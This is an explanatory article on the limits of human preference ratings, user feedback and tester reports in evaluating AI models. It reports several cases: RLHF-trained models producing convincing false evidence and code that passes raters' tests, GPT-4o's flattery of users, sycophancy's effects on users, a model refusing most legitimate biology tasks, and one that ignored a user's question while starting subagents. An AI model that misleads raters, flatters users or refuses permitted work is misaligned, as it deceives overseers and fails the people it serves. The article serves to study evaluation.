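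Each participant saw either approving or disapproving replies, so the experiments did not produce a preference rate. But we can estimate from the reported interval that a random person in the live chat's approving group would rate their model higher than a random person in the disapproving group would rate theirs about 59% of the time, a difference large enough that a developer might well announce it.

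The comparison also exaggerates the choice that most users face. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the disapproving model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked an unfair scolding more than they enjoyed the praise. The study had no neutral model because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, so the approving answer was not always the worse one. The imagined disputes are better evidence on that point because the forum had already judged them, although its verdicts reflect its own norms.

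### Errors that raters miss

A rater who wants only the correct answer can still choose the worse answer if its error is hard to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training with a reward model described earlier, makes this more likely.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of careful reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the code.

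For the passages, the team trained one model with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem. This stood in for human approval, because students in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The results of the two tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

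| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific to the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were not simply seeing harder questions. They were also no less careful, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

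The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. Their arguments were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their programs had fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, and were harder to read. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the first test a student wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, but it passed every test the student tried.

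These results need a serious qualification, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passage task had been nearly impossible during training. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models didn't see the story at all. Training under these conditions could make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

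Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena-vote version with full stories and a newer model, which could reason before answering. In this rerun, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Their work greatly weakens Wen and colleagues' claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does less to weaken the finding about raters. Careful raters with three minutes and the full passage still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, regardless of how the models' arguments came to be persuasive.

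The time limit probably explains a lot of the raters' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read. Even before training, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why longer outputs are harder to judge

The experiments above used outputs that a person can read in a few minutes. Agents now produce reports, spreadsheets and software that take hours to check, which makes it much less practical for raters to check them thoroughly.

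Suppose two models each write a report containing 200 factual claims. Four of the first model's claims are wrong, and eight of the second's. A rater has time to check five claims in each report, chosen at random. The rater has about a 10% chance of finding an error in the better report and a 19% chance in the worse one. In 73% of comparisons, they will find no error in either report and have to choose on other grounds, such as which reads better. The second model makes twice as many mistakes, but that would barely affect the preference rate.

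If the rater checked 50 claims in each report, the share of comparisons in which they found no error would fall to 3%. The rater could check every claim in a short answer that makes five.

Raters choose which claims to check, and good raters start with the ones that look doubtful. This helps only when wrong claims look more doubtful than right ones. Developers fix the mistakes people notice, so those that remain in a better model are more likely to be ones people overlook. As a model improves, raters may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, even if it makes fewer of them.

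An agent's work can also contain errors that are not visible in the finished product. A spreadsheet may add up correctly but use last year's prices, which raters can't discover without opening the source file. A summary of fifty documents may leave out the one that mattered, and raters can't notice the omission unless they know what the summary should have included.

### What better checking recovers

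Expertise helps, but experts also need time and a reason to check the answer carefully. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors scored better than ones that were too short or ungrammatical. This result combines all the judges, so the experts may have done better than the others. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew how to program and earned more for correct verdicts, but they still misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs.

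Expert knowledge also can't replace a result that doesn't exist yet, as with the untested research ideas in Si and colleagues' study.

Raters can miss factual errors even when they have access to sources. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors. They may have spent too little time checking. They received 60 pence for each pair of outputs and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes checking two texts for several kinds of error. An evaluator who wants raters to check sources has to pay for the time and should record which claims they checked.

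Running code against thorough tests catches many of the errors that raters miss. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, but a few simple tests gave them false confidence. The full set of tests would have exposed every program the study counted as wrong, because the study defined a wrong program as one that failed any of those tests. An evaluator could run such tests before the comparison and show raters the results, so that they could concentrate on what tests don't measure, such as whether the code is easy to maintain.

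Changing the order of the questions can also help, and it takes almost no extra effort. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed the errors more closely than did scores from people who judged only overall quality. However, this only gives more weight to the errors raters find, so it doesn't help with errors they miss.

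Thorough checking is slow. The GDPval experts took more than an hour for each comparison of professional work. Detecting a 56% preference rate needs about 730 decisive judgements, which would take at least 730 hours at that pace. A faster approach is to have specialists check a random sample of outputs in depth and report the error rate they find next to the preference rate from a larger group.

### When style is part of quality

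Much of what researchers call bias can be defended as good judgement. A correct explanation is little use to a reader who can't follow it, and headings can save someone ten minutes in a long document. An answer may be longer because it includes the steps that a student needs. A kind reply to someone who has just lost a job is better than a cold one with the same information. Users know their own needs on all of these points better than an evaluator does, and it would be odd to tell them that the answer they found more helpful was really worse.

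Style control can remove credit for real merit along with the bias. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality in ways the regression can't detect. On a reasoning question, for example, working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. If voters favor answers that show these steps, style control will attribute part of that preference to length and lower the model's rating. Arena has made a similar point about its adjustment for sentiment, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

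The adjusted rating estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. This is useful to a company that plans to dictate the format, but the ordinary rating may be better for someone who will read the answers as they come. The adjusted rating is not the "true" rating with the bias removed, because the regression can't show how much of the effect of length is bias. To measure that, an evaluator could randomly assign raters to see padded or trimmed versions of the same answer. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

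The defence works best when the user can see everything that matters to the choice. If someone asks for a wedding toast and prefers the warmer of two drafts, no hidden fact could prove them wrong. The same is true of layout, level of detail and reading difficulty, at least when the person judging will also use the answer. A paid rater's taste counts for less, because the actual user may want something shorter.

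Raters who choose a false statement or a program that fails on unusual inputs want a correct answer and have misjudged which one it is, so their choice is an error rather than a matter of taste. A preference for confident answers can be reasonable or mistaken. Firm advice is valuable when the adviser is firm only about things they know, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment a hidden instruction set the tone, so readers could not use it to judge whether the facts were right.

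Flattery is the hardest case, because some people want comfort and are entitled to ask for it. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the approving model as "objective" or "honest", about as often as other participants described the disapproving model that way. Many apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion. Each dispute also involved another person, whose interests the user's rating did not represent.

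An evaluator could separate raters' tastes from their mistakes by asking them to choose twice. Before the second choice, specialists would tell them which claims were false, which tests failed and what each answer left out. If raters still chose the longer or warmer answer, their preference would deserve respect. The share who switched would show how much of the original preference rate depended on problems they had missed.

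## Feedback from users of live products

A company with a popular product can find out what people prefer without hiring raters. It can give a new model to some of its users, who write requests for their own purposes, and watch how they respond. OpenAI does this with a small number of ChatGPT users before it releases an update, and looks at their ratings, choices between pairs of responses and how they use the product.

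| Measure | Who responds | What the developer records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users who bother to click | A verdict on one response | Everyone else's opinion, and faults the user didn't notice |
| Side-by-side choice | Users who see two responses and pick one | A pairwise comparison on the user's own request | How the rest of the conversation would have gone |
| Repeat use, or retention | Every user, without answering a question | Whether each person comes back the next day or week | Why they came back |
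| A/B test | Users of both versions, assigned at random | The difference between versions on any of these measures | Anything the developer doesn't measure |

A/B tests have advantages over panels of raters. The two groups of users differ only by chance, so if one group comes back more often than chance can explain, the model is the cause. Users don't normally know which version they have, so the test is blinded. A large company can also include far more people than it could hire as raters. But the developer has to choose what to compare between the groups.

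Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful for finding faults, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They are less useful for comparing models, because the people who click are not a random sample. Suppose 90% of responses satisfy the user, satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time. Then 75% of the clicks are positive. If a warmer model makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, 86% of the clicks are positive, even though the same share of responses satisfies the user.

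A side-by-side choice avoids that problem for the users who make one, and they will use the answer themselves. However, they came to get something done and may choose after reading a few lines. They also judge a single reply, so their choice can't show that a model's manner becomes tiresome after twenty replies.

Retention data include people who never rate anything. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends the measure because people return to a product they find useful, but concedes that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. Return rates also don't distinguish a person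 who returns every day with a new problem from one who returns because yesterday's answer failed.

Developers also use this kind of evidence to adjust models after launch. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Users who notice a delay can't tell when a longer one would have prevented a mistake. OpenAI says it runs experiments to balance speed against quality. The change also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for harder questions, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

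### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, a short one during the episode and a longer one on 2 May 2025. With the Times investigation, these accounts make the update the best-documented case of user feedback misleading a developer.

OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

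The company's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of requests instead of live users, also had good results. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and other areas. The expert testers' doubts came from OpenAI's remaining check, the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI weighed their sense that HH was slightly off against the good results and decided to launch it.

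The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By 26 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

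*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", but it was more balanced only in comparison with HH, the version it replaced. The restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

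### Ratings in training and ratings at launch

OpenAI used its users' ratings both in training and in deciding to launch. The two uses need separate explanations, because a company could fix either one and still have trouble with the other.

During training, a model earns rewards from several sources, and the developer decides how much each one counts. A simplified version with two sources is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

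where *r*₁ is the main reward, *r*₂ is a reward based on thumbs clicks, and the *w*s are their weights. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.7. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply earns 0.72 and the flattering reply 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering reply comes out ahead by 0.65 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

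OpenAI's early assessment is that the thumbs reward and other changes in the April update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs reward.

GG's behaviour is a reason for some caution about that explanation. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in the March version. But it's unclear whether the reward was new, because the first of the two accounts describes learning from thumbs clicks as part of OpenAI's normal practice.

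The ratings' role at launch is much clearer, since OpenAI says they were the deciding evidence that HH was ready. Removing the clicks from training would not have made this evidence reliable, because if HH had become flattering for some other reason, users would presumably have liked it just as much in the A/B test. A separate test for flattery could have caught the problem even with the clicks in training.

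### Why the tests missed the flattery

The A/B test may have measured exactly what it was supposed to. OpenAI has not published any evidence that the average user's approval fell after the launch. The loudest complaints came from people who chose to post online, and they, like the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are not a random sample of users. Most users may well have gone on liking HH while a minority found it absurd.

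Users could like it partly because they judged each reply when they read it. Someone who hears that their business idea has potential may click thumbs-up straight away and learn a year later that the idea was bad. In its first account, OpenAI blamed this focus on short-term feedback. Flattery is also hard to recognise within one conversation. A user who reads that their plan is brilliant can't tell that ChatGPT is praising everyone else's plan too, and the pattern became obvious only when people posted their conversations.

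OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

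Averages can also conceal serious harm to a few people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It isn't established how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, and the cases weren't limited to HH. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if a new version harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly change.

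The staff who talked to the model were best placed to notice its sycophancy. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag it during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Its account gives no indication that anyone had asked them to look for flattery.

### How much weight the testers' doubts deserved

OpenAI concluded that it should give such impressions from testers more weight in future. In this case they correctly suggested a problem that the numbers didn't show. But by OpenAI's account, the testers had not identified what the fault was. Their description, "slightly off", could have meant that the model was too chatty, too cold or just unfamiliar, and a company can't withhold every update that feels unfamiliar to its staff.

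The value of a vague objection depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI does not report. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 27 of the other 90. Only 23% of objections would then be right, and a company that gave its testers a veto would block more than three good updates for every bad one.

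That is a good argument against an automatic veto, but it does little to justify launching anyway. In this example, an objection more than doubles the chance that the update has a serious fault, and OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Someone could have checked in an afternoon by giving HH deliberately bad business plans and comparing its replies with GG's.

The Times investigation makes OpenAI's decision harder to defend. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The newspaper reported that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account and the employees' could both be accurate if staff discussed the problem there but never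 recorded it as a test finding. The employees spoke anonymously about a decision that had gone badly, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing to have missed a warning rather than ignored one.

The remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth. If the testers never named the problem, they needed a list of known faults to look for. If they did, OpenAI needed a rule about who must respond to such a warning before a launch can go ahead.

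### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, if necessary on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give direct feedback before a release
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
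- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback and would let users choose among several default personalities.

The clearest progress is in testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the version that answers most questions, scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses to real users during early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, it was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

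This is the measurement that OpenAI lacked in April. However, the card does not give the underlying rates, so a 75% fall could mean from 8% of responses to 2% or from 0.8% to 0.2%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to flatter in ways the graders overlook. The results from live conversations are more reassuring than those from the fixed set only if OpenAI graded them differently.

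OpenAI has tested later releases more broadly. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes simulated long conversations that test for emotional reliance. GPT-5.5 Instant scored somewhat worse on these than its predecessor, though the difference was not significant, and OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the disparities between the simulated and online results. The card's safety section doesn't include a sycophancy score like GPT-5's.

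The same card describes a better use for user feedback, as a source of difficult test cases. OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and tested GPT-5.5 Instant on them. A grader that could search the web scored the answers, so the score did not depend on user approval.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches on qualitative evidence, since outsiders rarely hear about models that a company decides not to release. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention such a case. They do describe the withdrawal of a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after its release, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. That signal was quantitative and arrived after the release.

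The notes don't mention an opt-in alpha phase either. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in 2026, but only with a small group of trusted partners and organisations, and not in ChatGPT. Such a preview could reveal many faults, but it would not show how ordinary users respond to weeks of personal conversation.

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce small updates. One entry from March 2026 is mostly about the model's habit of ending replies with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A measure that rewards longer conversations could easily favour that habit, although OpenAI doesn't explain where it came from. OpenAI has been worse at keeping its promise to explain known limitations. Two entries from June 2025 have a section on limitations, but none of the five updates to the Instant models listed between January and May 2026 does.

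OpenAI now offers a choice of personalities, but there is less public evidence on whether it has kept its promise to value long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI said, without giving details, that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

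*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes the "code red" in December. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" instead of having human professionals vet ChatGPT's output. Futurism predicts that this will lead to more sycophancy. It might not, because better use of these signals could include filtering out flattery, but the commercial pressure that favoured HH clearly remained.

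### Approval over weeks of use

Longer tests seem like the obvious way to avoid relying on short-term approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. All three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions.

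Throughout the study, people rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful, felt better after them and more strongly intended to follow its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. A developer running an A/B test would have seen the sycophantic version clearly win in both the first and third weeks.

The drawback appeared when people were asked how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions, which a product team might never ask. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small. A random person from the sycophantic group would report lower satisfaction than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. They had also chosen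 topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so everyday use might have less effect.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice inside a product would record which version people preferred but not why.

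Users' approval sometimes becomes a better guide to their interests over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with AI that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other version did, but that benefit shrank with repeated sessions and brought no lasting gain in wellbeing. Because the early enthusiasm faded, a longer test would have reflected users' interests better than a short one.

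Whether people act on a model's advice is no better a measure of their interests. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that after talking to an AI for 20 minutes, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. They would presumably follow advice they liked whether or not it was good.

Heavy use is also ambiguous evidence of a model's quality. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have turned to ChatGPT more often. An A/B test could help separate these explanations by giving one group a version that encourages less use, but the developer would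 have to ask both groups about their lives outside the product.

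## Reports from early testers, customers and staff

Before a model is released, some people use it for real work and describe what happened. Developers learn more from these reports than from clicks and return visits, which can show that users like a model but reveal little about what it did for them. The reports can cover things a rater would never see in a quick comparison, such as how the model behaved late in a long job. They also depend on whom the developer asked, what those people expected, and which of their remarks the developer published.

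### How a remark becomes a quotation

In February 2026, Anthropic published an account of early testing for Claude Opus 4.6. Days before the launch, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to "pre-production research models", which could still change. The customers tried them on their own work and told Anthropic what worked and what didn't. They also had to find out whether the model was ready for their own products on launch day.

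Four of these customers described their methods. Harvey asked experienced lawyers to try the model on legal tasks while its researchers ran it through BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test, on which it scored 90.2%. Shopify's engineers put the model into planning routines they had already built. Lovable combined benchmarks with "vibe checks", in which engineers build apps to get a feel for a model. At bolt.new, another app-building company, staff avoided sharing their first impressions so that they wouldn't influence one another, though by the end of the first day they had a shared document full of observations. Even a few hours of separation helps, because people who have all read the same excited message don't form their opinions independently.

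The testers started with their hardest problems, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally good and each solves 60% of a company's difficult problems, though not always the same ones. If a tester gives the new model only the problems the old one failed to solve, the new model will solve some of them, while the old model's score on that set will be zero. To find out which model is better, the tester would also have to give the new model the problems the old one solved.

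One of bolt.new's developers had a faulty graph that the previous model had failed to fix at least five times. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first attempt. Five failures are unlikely to be bad luck, so this is decent evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at diagnosing that one bug. Anthropic also quotes bolt.new's vice-president of marketing, who says that Opus 4.6 diagnosed "bugs on the first try" that earlier models had failed to solve. Someone who saw only the quotation would assume there were several such bugs, which may be true, but Anthropic describes only one.

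Testers have good reason to be candid with Anthropic in private, since their feedback shapes the version it ships. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, calls himself and his colleagues "partners in development". Testers have less reason to be candid in public. A company about to sell a product built on the new model gains nothing by advertising the model's faults, and it may want to be invited to the next round of testing. Not all of the feedback on Opus 4.6 was favourable, but Anthropic's account contains no specific criticism of the model.

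When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it presented customer comments as "a selection" in the customers' own words. It did not explain how it had chosen them or who had approved the wording. Mowshowitz thinks AI wrote the testimonials for Fable 5.2, although he finds them more substantial than earlier ones. That is only his impression, and a customer can sign an AI-drafted statement that is true. But if he is right, the warmth of the wording is weak evidence of how the customer felt.

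Quoted customers often don't say when they tested the model or which version they had, even though it may have changed before launch. By contrast, METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2 dates the observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and identifies the snapshot as the one that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early".

### Stripe's one-day migration

Stripe reported observing Fable 5 complete a migration in a day, and estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

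The observation is impressive but vague. Fifty million lines is the size of the whole codebase, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them the model changed. A migration can mean replacing one outdated command wherever it appears, or the far harder task of redesigning how a system's parts work together.

The two-month figure is an estimate, because Anthropic doesn't describe any team doing the same migration by hand. Comparing Fable 5 with manual work also favors the new model, since Stripe's engineers could presumably have used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold, or written a program to make the changes. If Opus 4.8 would have needed three days, Fable 5 was three times as fast as the realistic alternative rather than forty times as fast.

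Anthropic doesn't say whether Stripe tried other large jobs or how many attempts this one took. Its claim would be true whether Fable 5 had succeeded at everything Stripe gave it or had failed at nine other migrations, and a company planning its own migration would want to know which.

The day may also cover only the model's working time, and not the time people spent defining the change, checking the result, fixing any problems and putting the new code into use. Suppose five engineers would have needed 43 days to do the job themselves, or 215 person-days. If they instead spent two working weeks reviewing the model's changes, the job took 50 person-days, and Fable 5 saved about three-quarters of the labour. That would still be an excellent result, but a much smaller saving than cutting two months of work to a day.

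Code review often becomes the bottleneck when companies start using AI agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Developers wrote code more productively, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which developers with AI tools write much more code but do not release as much new software.

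A migration may be easier to check than most code, because the software should usually do the same things as before. When a Shopify engineer had Opus 4.6 translate a large library from one programming language to another, the model checked its work against the library's existing tests. If Stripe also had thorough tests, its engineers might have needed only a few days to review the changes. Stripe's report is good evidence that Fable 5 can finish a very large job, but weak evidence of how much labour that saved, because neither Stripe nor Anthropic has published the review time.

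### What independent reviewers found

Every, a media company that also builds software, tested Fable 5.1 for about a week before its launch and published a review that praised the model highly but listed many faults. Anthropic provided the early access but, according to Every, had no input on the review. Every names its testers and describes many of their tasks, so readers can see whose work resembles their own.

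Dan Shipper and Kieran Klaassen, who relied on the model for coding, gave it Every's highest rating. The testers also found several jobs that it did badly, including some that an older model did better:

| Task | What Fable 5.1 did | How other models did |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting briefs with limits | Wrote 1,288 words when the limit was 1,000, and supplied 43 quotations when asked for eight to 12 | Opus 5 kept within every limit but timed out twice |
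| Accurate quotation | Five of 27 quotations were not in the source | Not given |
| Editing 20 old drafts | Found the editor's exact changes about as often as Opus 5, then discarded about half of them | Opus 5 kept most of the changes it found |
| Short posts for X | Scored near the bottom | GPT-5.6 Sol beat every Anthropic model |
| Work with many tools | Could do worse than Opus 5, because it worked fast and used few tokens | Opus 5 was steadier |

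Every's staff disagreed about what the editing result meant. The tester who ran the test decided to keep using Opus 5 for editing, while Shipper considered the new model a little worse but a lot faster. Both opinions are reasonable, and a reader with a deadline might agree with Shipper. A single preference rate would not have shown this trade-off between quality and speed.

Mowshowitz, who still edits with Opus 5.5, drew a similar distinction when he reviewed Fable 5.2. He expects that for most purposes the new model "will not be appreciably better" than Opus 5.5. Anthropic's customers could truthfully praise the new model's performance on very hard tasks even though most users might notice little difference.

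Testers who can explore freely find problems that nobody thought to include in a comparison. Klaassen interrupted one of Fable 5.1's long coding sessions to ask what it was doing. Instead of answering, the model kept starting subagents (helper agents that each take on part of a job). A blinded rater judging the finished software could not have discovered this.

Free exploration can also reveal that a model refuses certain work. The biology software company LatchBio ran 10,552 attempts at biology tasks and saw signs that Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 refused so many requests that the two were hard to compare. On one benchmark it answered only seven of 100 tasks. If an evaluator had discarded the refusals and asked experts to compare the remaining answers, Fable 5.1 might have won most of the seven comparisons, and a biologist who switched to it on that evidence would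 have been disappointed by the refusals.

These reviews also have weaknesses. Every's testers knew which model they were using, and two of Anthropic's previous releases had disappointed at least one of them. Some of their comparisons used instructions they had tuned for Opus 5, which put the new model at a disadvantage. They also ran many tasks only once, so a fault they saw may not be typical.

A structured test can help check testers' impressions. Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* reports that Fable 5.1 was competitive with Opus 5 in most categories and more efficient when it succeeded, but fell behind on a small set of tasks that involved heavy command-line use or assembling software from its components. This fits Every's impression that Opus 5 is steadier when a job needs many tools, although Snorkel AI warns that some of its categories were small. A vague doubt, like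 the one OpenAI's expert testers had about GPT-4o, is also much more useful once someone turns it into a test.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Many testers report how much time AI saves them, but these estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues compared developers' estimates with the measured effect of AI on how long their work took (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

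Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

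so a negative number means that AI saved time. They also adjusted for the difficulty of each task.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. At the end of the study, they believed it had saved them 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

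The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they worked on each task. But recording how long a job took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken with different tools, which a customer has to do to say that a migration would have taken two months.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. They also thought later models might speed up the same kind of work.

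The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

### METR's follow-up

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and models have improved enormously since. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time:

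| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

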